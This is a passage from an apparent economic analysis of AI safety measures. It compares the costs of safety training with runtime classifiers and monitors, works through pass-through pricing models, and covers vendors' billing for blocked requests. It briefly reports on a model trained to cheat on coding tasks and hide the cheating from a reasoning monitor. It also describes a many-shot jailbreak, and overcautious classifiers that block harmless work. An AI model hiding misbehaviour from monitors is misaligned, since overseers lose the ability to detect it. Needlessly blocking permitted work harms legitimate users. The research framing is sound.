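If SafeEnd has no fixed cost and k is equivalent to 0.02 seconds per query, the break-even volume for MTSA rises from 396,000 to 660,000. If k is 0.05 seconds or more, MTSA never becomes cheaper. Small values of k matter most when the alternative is a very cheap check such as a probe. Repeated training also raises the break-even volume, because F has to include every round. Five rounds of MTSA would raise it from 396,000 to almost 2 million.

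### Cheaper inference and more queries

Inference is quickly becoming cheaper. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to *The plunging price of thought*, a report from the research group Epoch AI (Roodman, 2026). For example, in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a science test at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents per question (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

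Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving mathematics problems fell about 3-fold a year on one test and 25-fold on another.

A lower c raises the break-even volume and so favours runtime checks. If the cost of adding ten example refusals fell 13-fold and the cost of MTSA stayed the same, Q* would rise from 66,000 to 858,000. But cheaper chips reduce the cost of training too, and if F and c fell by the same proportion, Q* would not change. F has probably fallen more slowly than c, though. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, say the price of a given level of performance is falling six times faster than the price of computing, which suggests that much of the saving comes from better models and software. The cost of safety checks may fall more slowly than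 Epoch AI's figures suggest, because a classifier has to keep up with new attacks, not just match last year's performance.

Growing use, by contrast, favours training, because it brings the break-even date closer while leaving Q* unchanged. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

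Suppose a service starts with 10,000 queries a day and a break-even volume of 66,000 queries, which it reaches in 6.6 days. A year later, its traffic is 4.6 times as high and c has fallen 13-fold. The break-even volume is now 858,000 queries, which takes about 19 days to reach. In this example, cheaper inference outweighs traffic growth. The real effect could differ, because capacity is only a rough guide to the number of queries. Agents may also use the extra capacity for longer tasks, which give a check more text to read and raise c.

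### Training that replaces or assists a runtime check

A company can sometimes turn a runtime cost into a fixed one by training the same behaviour into the model's weights. SafeEnd makes the model read an example refusal with every query. That refusal comes from an earlier method that uses it only once, as the sole example for fine-tuning a model.

Chen and colleagues argue that the two uses work in similar ways. The attack that SafeEnd was designed to stop fills the prompt with many examples of a model answering harmful questions. Their analysis suggests that each example shifts the model's activations in roughly the same direction as fine-tuning on it would, and that a refusal shifts them back. Placing a refusal at the end of the prompt reduced the attack's success rate to 4.2% on one set of requests, but placing it at the start, where deployers usually put their safety instructions, left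 the rate at 58%.

Beam's developer did something similar on a larger scale by training its safety model's abilities into the final model. Users get the benefit of the safety training without the cost of running two models.

Training can also improve the runtime checks themselves. Some monitors read a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, but they fail if the reasoning has little to do with what the model goes on to do. Anwar and colleagues address this by having the model write several pieces of reasoning for the same prompt, each followed by an output. They reward each piece according to:

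reward = (log p − log p̄) / length of the output

Here, p is the probability of the output given the reasoning before it, and p̄ is the average probability of the same output given each piece of reasoning. The reward is high when a piece of reasoning makes its own output much easier to predict than the other pieces do. The training also penalises changes in the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code.

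Researchers tested the method on a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37% after it, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated in fewer cases, 27% instead of 86%. In models without this problem, the training made unsafe behaviour easier to predict, both from the reasoning and with probes. A developer pays for the training once and makes a check it already runs more effective, though longer reasoning may add to the cost of each query.

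Runtime checks are still useful after filtering. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might after a web search. Probes can help in such cases. In Rathi and Radford's tests, a probe on a filtered model distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as one on an unfiltered model. It was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer that wants to block one area of medicine and allow another may need a separate classifier.

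## How a per-query cost is shared between sellers and buyers

A runtime check gives the seller a reason to raise its price because it adds to the cost of answering each query, which a training fix usually does not do. A profit-seeking company therefore has to compare the whole cost of the training fix with only the part of the runtime check's cost that it cannot pass on to customers.

### Competitive markets

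Pass-through is the share of a rise in marginal cost that appears in the price. If a check adds $4 to the cost of serving a batch of queries and the price rises by $3, pass-through is 75%. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) explains how pass-through depends on the market, building on Fleeming Jenkin's work from the early 1870s.

Jenkin showed that the final division of a cost does not depend on who pays the bill first. Suppose the developer stops paying for the check and instead charges buyers a $4 safety fee on each batch. Buyers care about the total price, so the developer has to cut its listed price by $1, and buyers again pay $3 more than before.

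In a competitive market, where no seller is large enough to influence the price, pass-through is:

ρ = 1 / (1 + εD/εS)

Here, εD is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and εS is the percentage by which the quantity offered for sale rises. If εD is 1 and εS is 3, pass-through is 75%, so buyers bear 75% of a small cost increase and sellers bear 25%. If sellers can rent as many chips as they like at the same price, εS is practically unlimited and pass-through is close to 100%.

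*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes independent developers as very sensitive to price, users of consumer chatbots as moderately sensitive and makers of business software as less so. This ranking is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about each group, not on measured demand. If it is right, sellers would bear more of a safety check's cost on traffic from independent developers than from makers of business software.

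### A market with one seller

A monopolist chooses its price, so pass-through also depends on the shape of demand. Weyl and Fabinger's formula becomes:

ρ = 1 / (1 + (εD − 1)/εS + 1/εms)

The last term measures the curvature of demand. If each additional query costs the same to serve, the middle term disappears. If the demand curve is also a straight line, the last term equals 1 and pass-through is 50%. With other demand curves, pass-through can be 100% or more.

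An example shows why half of a cost increase reaches buyers. Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars of a batch of queries and Q is the number of batches sold in a month. Each batch costs $20 to serve. To sell one more batch, the seller has to lower the price of all of them, so an extra batch adds 100 − 2Q dollars of revenue. The seller increases sales until this added revenue equals the $20 marginal cost, which happens at 40 batches and a price of $60. If marginal cost rises by $1, the seller cuts sales by half a batch, which raises the price by 50 cents.

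The table shows the effect of adding a check with a 24% overhead, close to that of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, or a 1% overhead, like that of their successor. Buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid.

| | No check | 24% overhead | 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | $20.00 | $24.80 | $20.20 |
| Price | $60.00 | $62.40 | $60.10 |
| Batches sold | 40 | 37.6 | 39.9 |
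| Seller's profit | $1,600 | $1,414 | $1,592 |
| Buyers' gain | $800 | $707 | $796 |

The 24% check costs the seller about $186 a month and buyers about $93. Although the seller passes on half of the extra cost per batch through a higher price, it bears two-thirds of the total loss. It spends $180 on the check and recovers $90 through the higher price, but it also loses $96 in margin because it sells 2.4 fewer batches, each of which used to earn it $40.

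Suppose a training fix could give the seller the same protection with no marginal cost. The seller would choose it only if it cost less than $186 for each month the model stayed on sale. With a 1% overhead, the limit is about $8. Making the check cheaper has therefore removed most of the financial reason to replace it with training.

When choosing between the 24% check and a training fix, the seller ignores the $93 a month that the check costs buyers. A training fix at $230 a month would cost less than the $279 that the seller and buyers together lose to the check, but the seller would still run the check because its own share of that loss is $186. At a 1% overhead, the seller would choose the option that is more expensive overall only if the training fix cost between $8 and $12 a month.

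### Several sellers

With a few sellers, pass-through usually lies between the monopoly and competitive results. In one standard model, each of n sellers decides how much to supply and the market sets the price. With straight-line demand and a constant marginal cost, Weyl and Fabinger's general formula then reduces to:

ρ = n / (n + 1)

A single seller passes on half of a cost increase to buyers, two sellers pass on two-thirds, and four pass on 80%, assuming every seller's cost rises by the same amount. The economics consultancy Oxera notes in *If you don’t know, you can pass* (2019) that a firm may pass on little or nothing if its rivals do not face the same increase.

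That matters for safety checks because one developer may adopt a check before the others do. In the example market, two sellers each earn $711 a month without the check, at a price of $46.67. If both adopt the 24% check, the price rises by $3.20 and each loses $83. If only one adopts it, the price rises by $1.60, the adopter loses $160, and its rival gains $88 because some customers switch. So a developer loses about twice as much by running the check alone as it would under a rule that binds everyone, unless customers will pay more for a safer service.

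This problem may be worst for companies that host open-weight models, because many of them sell access to the same weights. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that the prices charged for two of Meta's Llama 3 models were less than twice the cost of renting the chips. Hosts have other costs too, so their true margins were probably smaller. Such a host could hardly absorb a 24% overhead for long, and it would lose customers if it alone raised its price.

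Competition can also strengthen the incentive to find a training fix. Suppose many sellers run the 24% check and competition pushes the price down to their marginal cost of $24.80. A seller that alone discovers an equally good training fix can charge slightly less, win the whole market and earn almost $4.80 on each of about 75 batches, or $361 a month. That is nearly twice what the fix would save the monopolist. But if rivals copy the fix, the price falls to $20 and the seller never recovers the cost of the research.

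### Fixed costs and entry

In the example, the seller chooses its price by comparing the revenue and cost of one more batch. A $200 monthly bill for safety training changes neither, so the best price is still $60 and profit falls by the full $200. If the bill were more than $1,600, the seller would close.

Economists sometimes treat fixed costs as relevant to prices. Compass Lexecon (2022), another consultancy, notes that competition regulators usually presume fixed costs hardly matter when they study mergers, but consider them critical when they investigate whether a firm is selling at a loss to drive out rivals. According to *Appendix 7.2*, a document on household energy from the UK's competition authority, some costs that are fixed at first can also be expected to become marginal in the long run. The cost of safety training could become marginal if, for example, a developer has to repeat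 the training more often as more people use the model and find new jailbreaks.

A fixed cost can hurt buyers by keeping new sellers out. Suppose a second company could enter the example market, where it would earn $711 a month before fixed costs and spend $600 a month on training and staff. It would make a profit of $111, so it enters, and the price falls from $60 to $46.67. Now suppose a law requires each developer to spend $200 a month on safety training. The newcomer would lose $89 a month, so it stays out and the price remains at $60. Buyers are about $622 a month worse off than if it had entered. The existing seller earns $1,400 after paying the $200, about twice the $711 it would have earned without the law, when it would have had a competitor.

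The law does not raise the price in this example, so a study that measured only price increases would miss its main effect. The fixed costs of runtime checks can discourage companies from entering the market too.

### Per-token prices, subscriptions and free use

The theory applies most directly to prices per token. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) presents a model of the market in which a seller's best price per task does not depend on how much a customer buys. This fits the flat rates that developers usually charge. A check that adds to the cost of each token gives the seller a reason to raise that rate.

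Sellers tend to choose round prices, so a small cost increase may not change the price. If a developer prices only in whole dollars per million tokens, a check that would otherwise raise the price by 5 cents will usually leave it unchanged, but will occasionally raise it by a whole dollar. *Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes* (2026) proves that, in a simple but general model, this kind of pricing leaves average pass-through unchanged.

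A flat subscription works differently because an extra query costs the user nothing. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 600 queries, which cost the seller one cent each. A check with a 24% overhead adds $1.44 to the seller's monthly cost, and the seller bears all of it at first. The seller could eventually raise the fee. The pass-through formulas would then apply to the subscription price, because the check adds to the cost of each subscriber.

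The seller could also pass on the cost by shrinking the product while keeping its price, a method Oxera describes. To keep its computing bill at $6, the seller would have to cut the allowance from 600 queries to 484, which would raise the price per query from 3.3 cents to 4.1 cents for anyone who uses the whole allowance. A subscriber who sends 300 queries a month would not be affected. With a 1% overhead, the allowance would fall by only six queries.

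AI companies already use usage limits to control costs. In *What AI usage brakes mean for your SaaS plan* (Owen, 2026), a pricing consultant recommends slowing or capping the heaviest users before raising prices. The consultant estimates that limits affecting about 4% of users might solve 60–80% of a company's cost problem. OpenAI restored a five-hour usage cap for some ChatGPT Plus services in August 2026, according to *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (The AI Downside, 2026), a collection of user complaints. Neither source links the limits to safety checks, but a seller could recover the cost of a check in the same way.

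Slower service at the same price also gives buyers less for their money. In McDougall and Sankaralingam's model, buyers differ in how much they will pay for speed, and a seller that offers two speeds earns 26–66% more than one that offers only the better of the two. A check that delays answers would therefore reduce the value of the faster service, even if it used very little computing power.

Competition can prevent a seller from tightening its limits. Megalaa, Kan and Patel report in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (2026) that Anthropic repeatedly withdrew planned cuts to its subscriptions, partly because OpenAI's limits were generous. They describe subscriptions across the industry as heavily subsidised and estimate that Anthropic gets only about 10% of its revenue from its own.

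Free users pay nothing, so the seller cannot recover the cost of checking their queries by raising their price. If nine queries in ten come from free users, a check that costs 0.24 cents per query costs the seller 2.4 cents for every paid query. But serving one more paid query does not add free traffic, so the cost of checking free traffic, like a fixed cost, gives the seller no reason to charge paying customers more. The seller can absorb the cost, show more advertising, or give free users fewer queries or a weaker model.

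### Energy and emissions costs

Economists have measured pass-through in older industries, where costs and prices are easier to observe. Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020), in *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*, studied plants in six industries between 1972 and 1997. They estimated each plant's marginal cost from its price, inputs and output. They looked at cost changes caused by national fuel prices, which affected some plants more than others. When natural gas prices rose, for example, electricity costs increased most in states that generated much of their power from gas.

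On average, when higher energy prices added $1 to marginal cost, the price of the product rose by about 70 cents. A second method, based on the fuels each industry used, gave an estimate of about 59 cents. The increase varied widely between industries.

| Industry | Pass-through | Fall in sales when the price rises by 1% | Buyers' share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 144% | 2.8% | 63% |
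| Bread | 68% | 5.2% | 43% |
| Cement | 181% | 2.9% | 46% |
| Concrete | 78% | 4.3% | 58% |
| Gasoline | 32% | 0.1% | 31% |
| Plywood | 107% | 1.9% | 64% |

Cement producers raised their prices by more than their costs rose but still bore more than half of the resulting loss. They charged more than twice their marginal cost, so they lost a large profit on each sale that the higher prices drove away. A developer with a large margin on each query could be in the same position, and its price increase alone would be a poor measure of how much of the check's cost it had avoided.

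The estimates for bread and gasoline are less reliable because the fuel price data predicted those plants' costs poorly. All six products are also fairly uniform, whereas AI models differ in quality. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt the common assumption that buyers bear the whole cost, because Ganapati and colleagues rejected it for every industry.

Fabra and Reguant (2014) found higher pass-through for emissions costs in Spain's electricity market. Power companies needed permits to emit carbon dioxide, and they received permits for free. But a company that used a permit could no longer sell it, so the permit's market price was still a cost of generating electricity. *Emission Costs in Electricity Markets*, a summary from the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, reports that the resulting price increases gave the companies a windfall equal to 80% of the emissions costs.

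A developer that already owns its chips may spend no extra cash to run a check, but the check uses computing power that could have served paying customers. The revenue those customers would have paid is part of the check's real cost.

### Fixed compliance costs

*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) provides evidence on how fixed costs affect entry. In 1990, the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require permits for existing cement plants and extra environmental studies for new ones. These requirements raised fixed costs, but the law had little effect on the cost of producing a ton of cement because the government took another 12 years to finalise its limits on the newly regulated pollutants. Ryan could therefore study the increase in fixed costs almost in isolation.

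He used data from 1980 to 1999 to estimate the cost of building a plant from how often companies chose to build one. The average cost of entry was 22% higher after 1990, rising from $183 million to $223 million. Companies opened 15 plants before the change and 4 after it.

Ryan then simulated a typical market that began with two producers and had room for two more. With the higher entry cost, the market had four producers in 78 of 200 periods, compared with 132 at the old cost. The average cement price rose from $66.82 to $68.36 a ton, and buyers lost about $63 million over the whole simulation. The largest existing producer gained about $33 million, because the weaker competition was worth more to it than the permit was likely to cost.

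Ryan estimates that buyers and producers nationwide lost at least $810 million, not counting the benefits of cleaner air. The direction of this effect is more convincing than its size, because the estimated $41 million rise in entry costs may include the effects of other changes that made building a plant less attractive after 1990. Industry sources expected the new studies to cost only $5–10 million.

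The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a closer comparison because it affects computing. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared EU companies with similar US companies, using records from a large cloud provider for 2015 to 2021. Two years after the law took effect, the EU companies stored 26% less data than the US companies and used 15% less computing. From these changes, the study estimates that the law made data about 22% more expensive to use.

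Total production costs rose far less, by 0.62% for software companies, 0.16% for other services and 0.08% for manufacturers, because data was a small part of their spending. Similarly, if a deployer spends 5% of its budget on a model and its supplier passes on a 24% overhead in full, the deployer's total costs rise by 1.2%. The cost of data rose less for larger companies, which suggests that complying with the law was harder for small ones. The study excludes multinationals. It also does not measure prices, so it does not show how much of the cost reached customers.

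### Falling prices, scarce chips and selling at a loss

Applying these estimates directly to the AI market is risky for several reasons, including how fast prices fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* records a drop from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for a comparable or better model by early 2026. If costs fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, they fall by about a fifth every month. Passing on a 24% overhead in full would delay the decline by about a month, and a 1% overhead by less than two days. Customers would probably see a slightly smaller price cut instead of an increase. To measure pass-through, a researcher would need to compare the model with a similar one that had not added the check.

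Suppose instead that chips are scarce, and the single seller in the example has already paid for enough to serve 30 batches a month and cannot get more. Without a check, it charges $70 per batch. With a check that adds 24% overhead, the same chips can serve only 24.2 batches, so the price rises to $75.81 and the seller loses $266 a month. It lost only $186 when it could rent extra chips, because the check did not use chips needed to serve paying customers. With a 1% overhead, it would lose $12 a month.

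Scarcity can also make stronger competition lower pass-through, when it would usually raise it. Ritz (2023), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, shows that this happens if each extra unit costs even modestly more to produce than the last. Developers could be in this position if they had to pay more and more for additional chips.

The formulas also assume that the seller maximises its current profit. A company that wants to gain customers quickly may charge less than its marginal cost. If the seller in the example holds its price at $15, it sells 85 batches a month and loses $5 on each. The 24% check raises the loss to $9.80 per batch, which adds $408 a month. Buyers pay nothing extra as long as the seller's investors are willing to cover the loss. The seller therefore has more than twice as much to gain from replacing the check with a training fix as it did when it charged $60.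 At a 1% overhead, however, the check costs only $17 a month, so even a seller that cannot pass on any of the cost has little to gain from replacing it.

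## Who is billed for safety checks today

The company first billed for a runtime check may pass the cost on, but the bill still affects which checks companies run. Developers include most of their own checks in the price of the model. Cloud companies also sell separate filters to deployers, and some developers charge customers for requests that a check blocks.

### Checks included in the model's price

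Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to its *Release notes* (2026). That price includes the safety classifiers, and Anthropic lists no separate charge for them. Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting can use Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer checks, at the same price. If the checks have an overhead of about 1%, a proportional discount for Mythos users would be only 8 cents per million input tokens.

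Subscribers to Anthropic's Pro plan also pay for Fable by use. The plan's included usage doesn't cover Fable, so subscribers have to buy usage credits on top of their flat fee.

In November 2026, OpenAI still let developers use one of its safety checks, a moderation service, for free. The service scores text and images for harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illegal acts. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) attributes the free access to the company's commitment to making AI safer, and mentions a limit on how fast developers can send requests. The service has no separate categories for biological weapons or hacking, so it cannot replace the classifiers that developers run for those dangers.

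LLM Gateway, a company that resells access to other companies' models, began charging $0.00001 per moderation request ($10 per million) in August 2026, even though the underlying check is free. The company explains in *Moderations Pricing From August 7* (2026) that it still has to route, log and store each request.

### Checks sold separately

A deployer may want its own filters, for example to stop a bank's chatbot from giving investment advice. On *Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's list price is $0.15 per 1,000 text units for a filter that detects harmful content, and the same for one that blocks topics the deployer chooses. A text unit holds up to 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens. A filter for personal information costs $0.10 per 1,000 text units, and simple lists of banned words are free. A deployer that uses several filters pays for each.

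In December 2024, AWS cut the price of the content filter by 80% and that of the topic filter by 85%, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024), so the old prices must have been $0.75 and $1.00. AWS now also sells a content check for $0.07 through a separate interface, where detecting prompt attacks costs another $0.08. Customers of its European cloud pay more, about €0.26 for the standard content filter, according to its *Amazon Bedrock pricing*.

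Google Cloud checks 2 million tokens a month for free with *Model Armor* and charges $0.10 for each further million. Some of Google's security subscriptions include checks on 3 billion tokens a month.

Microsoft, like AWS, charges per block of up to 1,000 characters, which it calls a text record. *Azure AI Content Safety pricing* lists 5,000 free records a month, with the price of further records subject to change with the customer's contract and currency. Turbo360, a software company that publishes a guide to Azure costs, gives the standard price as $0.38 per 1,000 records.

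### The same filter on an expensive and a cheap model

Suppose a customer sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens and gets an answer of 500 tokens. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the price of Fable 5 and 5.1, the model costs:

1,000 × $10/1,000,000 + 500 × $50/1,000,000 = $0.035

The prompt fills four of AWS's text units and the answer fills two, so one filter costs 6 × $0.00015, or $0.0009. Google's check covers 1,500 tokens and costs $0.00015. The table ignores free allowances and compares these charges with the cost of the same query on a model fifty times cheaper.

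| Check | Cost per query | Added to a $0.035 query | Added to a $0.0007 query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $0.00015 | 0.4% | 21% |
| AWS, content check at the $0.07 price | $0.00042 | 1.2% | 60% |
| AWS, one standard filter | $0.00090 | 2.6% | 129% |
| Microsoft, at Turbo360's price | $0.00228 | 6.5% | 326% |
| AWS, filters for content, topics and personal information | $0.00240 | 6.9% | 343% |

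The percentages differ so much because the price of a filter depends on the length of the text, regardless of which model produced it. A deployer with a million of these queries a month would pay $900 for one AWS filter. That is a small addition to a $35,000 bill for the expensive model, but it is more than the $700 bill for the cheap model.

Some models already cost less per query than a safety filter. AWS charges $0.22 per million input tokens and $1.32 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the example query costs $0.00088, slightly less than one filter. On Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, the query costs $0.00034, and the filter costs 2.6 times as much. Gemma's weights come with no runtime checks, so the deployers who most need a separate filter can face the largest percentage increase in cost.

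The difference is even larger for short messages, because AWS and Microsoft charge for a whole block even when the text only partly fills it. A 20-token question and a 50-token answer would cost $0.000054 on the model that is fifty times cheaper. One AWS filter would add $0.0003, more than five times as much.

Falling model prices have the same effect. AWS still charged $0.15 for its standard content filter in August 2026, 20 months after the cut. If the price of a given level of model performance fell 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would have fallen about 70-fold over that time. A filter that added 2% to a deployer's bill in December 2024 would then add about 140%, unless the deployer had moved to a better and more expensive model.

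Deployers of cheap models can save money and still run some checks. Checking only the prompt would cut the AWS charge in the example by a third. The free word lists could be the first stage of a cascade, although they would miss anything phrased unexpectedly.

A deployer could also run its own classifier. AWS charges $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight safety model. If the model read the example query along with 500 tokens of rules and wrote a 100-token verdict, the check would cost about $0.00016, nearly the same as Google's. The GPU classifier that Majhi and colleagues tested cost $13.54 per million prompts, while AWS would charge at least $150 to run one filter on that many.

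Some of that difference covers upkeep. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the company updates its filters to deal with new attacks, which a deployer would otherwise have to do itself. But a small deployer with no safety engineers usually has to buy a filter or go without one, and on a cheap model, going without could cut its bill by more than half.

### What Anthropic charges for a blocked request

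If an AWS filter blocks a prompt, the deployer pays for the check but not for the model. If it blocks the answer, the deployer pays for both. In the $0.035 example, a blocked prompt costs $0.0006 and a blocked answer costs $0.0359.

Anthropic's rules are more complicated because the charge depends on when its classifier stops the request and for what reason. If the refusal comes before the model has produced any output, Anthropic charges for it in three categories:

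- biology, such as dangerous laboratory methods
- frontier model development, meaning help with building competing AI models
- reasoning extraction, meaning attempts to make the model reproduce its hidden reasoning

Anthropic does not charge for refusals before output in other categories, including cybersecurity. All refusals still count towards the customer's rate limits.

If the classifier stops the model partway through an answer, the customer pays for the whole prompt and the output up to that point, whatever the category. If the request then falls back to another model, the customer also pays for that model's work at its own rates.

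The table applies these rules to the example query on Fable 5. The fallback model is Opus 5, which costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The figures assume that token counts are the same for both models.

| What happens | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 answers normally | $0.0350 |
| Cybersecurity refusal before output, no fallback | $0 |
| Biology refusal before output, no fallback | $0.0100 |
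| Cybersecurity refusal before output, then Opus 5 answers | $0.0175 |
| Biology refusal before output, then Opus 5 answers | $0.0275 |
| Refusal after 200 tokens, Opus 5 writes the other 300 | $0.0335 |
| Refusal after 200 tokens, Opus 5 starts again | $0.0375 |

Opus 5 can continue a partial answer if the customer receives the text as the model generates it. If the customer asked for the answer all at once, Opus 5 starts over, and the customer pays for 200 tokens it never sees.

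In the example, a biology refusal followed by an answer from Opus 5 costs less than a normal answer from Fable 5. Using both models costs $15 per million prompt tokens and $25 per million answer tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5 alone. But the customer pays more for the weaker model's answer when the prompt is more than five times as long as the answer, which is common when a model reads long documents.

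### The credit for switching models

In a long conversation, a model can avoid processing the same text at every turn by storing its computation in a cache. Reading from the cache usually costs 10% of the normal input price. But one model cannot use another's cache, so a fallback model has to process the whole conversation again and store its own copy. Storing a copy normally costs 1.25 times the input price for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026).

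Anthropic gives customers a credit for the extra cost of storing a conversation for a second model after the first refuses to continue. If Fable 5 refuses at 100,000 tokens, storing the conversation for Opus 5 for five minutes would normally cost $0.625, but with the credit the customer pays the cache-reading price of $0.05. If the refusal was in the biology category, the customer also pays $0.10 for Fable 5's reading of the stored conversation.

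The credit applies automatically if Anthropic's servers or software tools handle the fallback. Customers who handle the fallback with their own software must claim the credit within five minutes and resend exactly the same prompt, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. Refusals in large batches of requests and refusals by Claude Haiku 5.5 carry no credit.

Anthropic also tries to keep customers from paying for a new refusal at every turn of a conversation. For about an hour after a fallback, its servers keep a record of which model took over and usually send later turns straight to that model.

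### Why Anthropic resumed charging

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that came before any output (Anthropic, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5 with classifiers that Bricken and colleagues called deliberately conservative, so customers did not pay when those classifiers blocked harmless work before the model produced anything. On 24 September, Anthropic started charging again for refusals before output in the three categories.

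Anthropic says it charges for refusals in some categories because it wants to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and because it measures few false positives in those categories. The timing fits this explanation. Anthropic had announced its 85% cut in biology interventions at the beginning of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Cybersecurity refusals remain free, and interventions in that category fell by only about 60%, and only for some users.

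The charge is too small to stop a determined attacker. Testers made about 198,000 attempts against the last system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If each attempt had been a 1,000-token prompt that Fable 5 refused, the refusals would have cost $1,980 in total. The charge is a stronger deterrent against attacks that fill the prompt with examples. At 100,000 tokens per prompt, the same number of refusals would cost $198,000 without caching. Someone running millions of automated attempts would also face a substantial bill. Previously, they would have paid only for attempts that produced some output.

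Even if false positives are few, most of the people who pay may not be attackers, because real attacks are rare too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* makes the stronger claim that false positive rates are lowest in these categories, but gives no figures. A harmless customer loses only a cent on a short prompt, so the charge itself is unlikely to do much harm.

A better objection to charging for refusals is that it weakens Anthropic's financial incentive to prevent mistaken ones. When refusals before output were free, Anthropic bore the computing cost of each mistake, but customers now pay for some of them. Anthropic could still lose those customers, though. The founder of a company that directs requests to different models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

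Public safety also cannot explain all three charges. Anthropic's terms restrict using its models to build competing ones, and a rival could copy a model's reasoning to help train its own model. Charging for refusals in these categories protects Anthropic's business, whether or not it also protects the public.

SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, charges a penalty instead. According to SpaceXAI's *Pricing*, customers of its main interface pay $0.05 for each request that its system blocks before the model generates anything. That is ten times the $0.005 that the example query would cost on Grok 4.7. At that rate, 198,000 blocked attempts would cost $9,900.

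The fee applies regardless of category or prompt length. A deployer with a million example queries a month and a false positive rate of 0.05% would pay $25 in fees on a $5,000 bill, or about 0.5%, which is close to what Google's check would add to a query on Fable 5.

In a December 2024 forum thread, *Openai keeps billing me for failed requests*, a developer complained of being billed more than $100 for mathematics questions that OpenAI had flagged and rejected.

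### Costs that appear on no invoice

Even a free check can lose a deployer customers if it delays answers. OpenAI can return moderation scores with a model's answer, but when the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the model has finished. A deployer that wants to see the scores before showing the answer has to hold back the whole answer, so at 100 tokens a second, a user waits five seconds for a 500-token answer. On Anthropic's service, falling back to a second model delays the first words because the second model starts only after the first has refused.

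False positives waste people's time. dw-eastwind (2026), a developer building a quotation system for industrial safety equipment, reported in June that Microsoft's filter had blocked a routine search for a gas detection tube. A blocked request can also disrupt the rest of a conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or reword the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the history, because the refusals will otherwise continue.

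The time people lose to false positives can easily cost more than the check itself. Suppose one query in 2,000 triggers a false positive, which takes someone whose time is worth $60 an hour five minutes to sort out. The loss averages $0.0025 per query, or 7% of the model's $0.035 price. Even if the developer passed on the full cost of a check with a 1% overhead, that price would rise by at most $0.00035.

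Developers also spend time preparing for refusals. Anthropic advises them to set up a fallback for every part of their software that sends requests, including any agents the main model starts. A refusal arrives as a successful response, so ordinary error monitoring will not detect it.

Customers may not know that a check has affected their answer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic faced criticism in June 2026 for downgrading some Fable 5 requests about frontier AI development without telling users. Anthropic then agreed to make those fallbacks visible. A hidden fallback may harm customers more than an open refusal, because a customer who gets a poor answer does not know to try another model.

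Some checks also require the customer to give up privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5.2 for 30 days and offers the model under a zero-retention agreement only with special permission. A law firm that cannot let a supplier store its clients' documents might have to use Opus 5, which is available without retention. Axios reported that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced new safeguards for business customers, which it says give equivalent protection while still allowing it to police misuse.

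Organisations with a legitimate need for restricted help can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. According to Anthropic's help page for Opus 5.5, the cybersecurity programme does not include that model, but approved organisations can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions.

Applying has a fixed cost, so small users pay the most per query. If an application takes ten hours of staff time at $100 an hour, a laboratory that sends 1,000 queries a year effectively pays an extra $1 per query in the first year, while a company that sends a million pays an extra tenth of a cent.

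Companies that resell access to a model also risk having Anthropic restrict their whole account because of one customer's misuse. Since October 2026, resellers have been able to tell Anthropic which customer made each request, so that it can restrict only the customer responsible. They have to add that information to their requests and keep track of customers Anthropic has banned.

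## Which measures labs have adopted, and how far cost explains it

Computing cost only partly explains which runtime checks companies have adopted since 2025. Anthropic has said that cost held back one of its checks, the first Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the cheaper successor, write that the original's overhead and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Companies have picked cheap designs where they could, but OpenAI has also paid for an expensive check on its most capable model, and Anthropic has left a cheap one off a weaker model.

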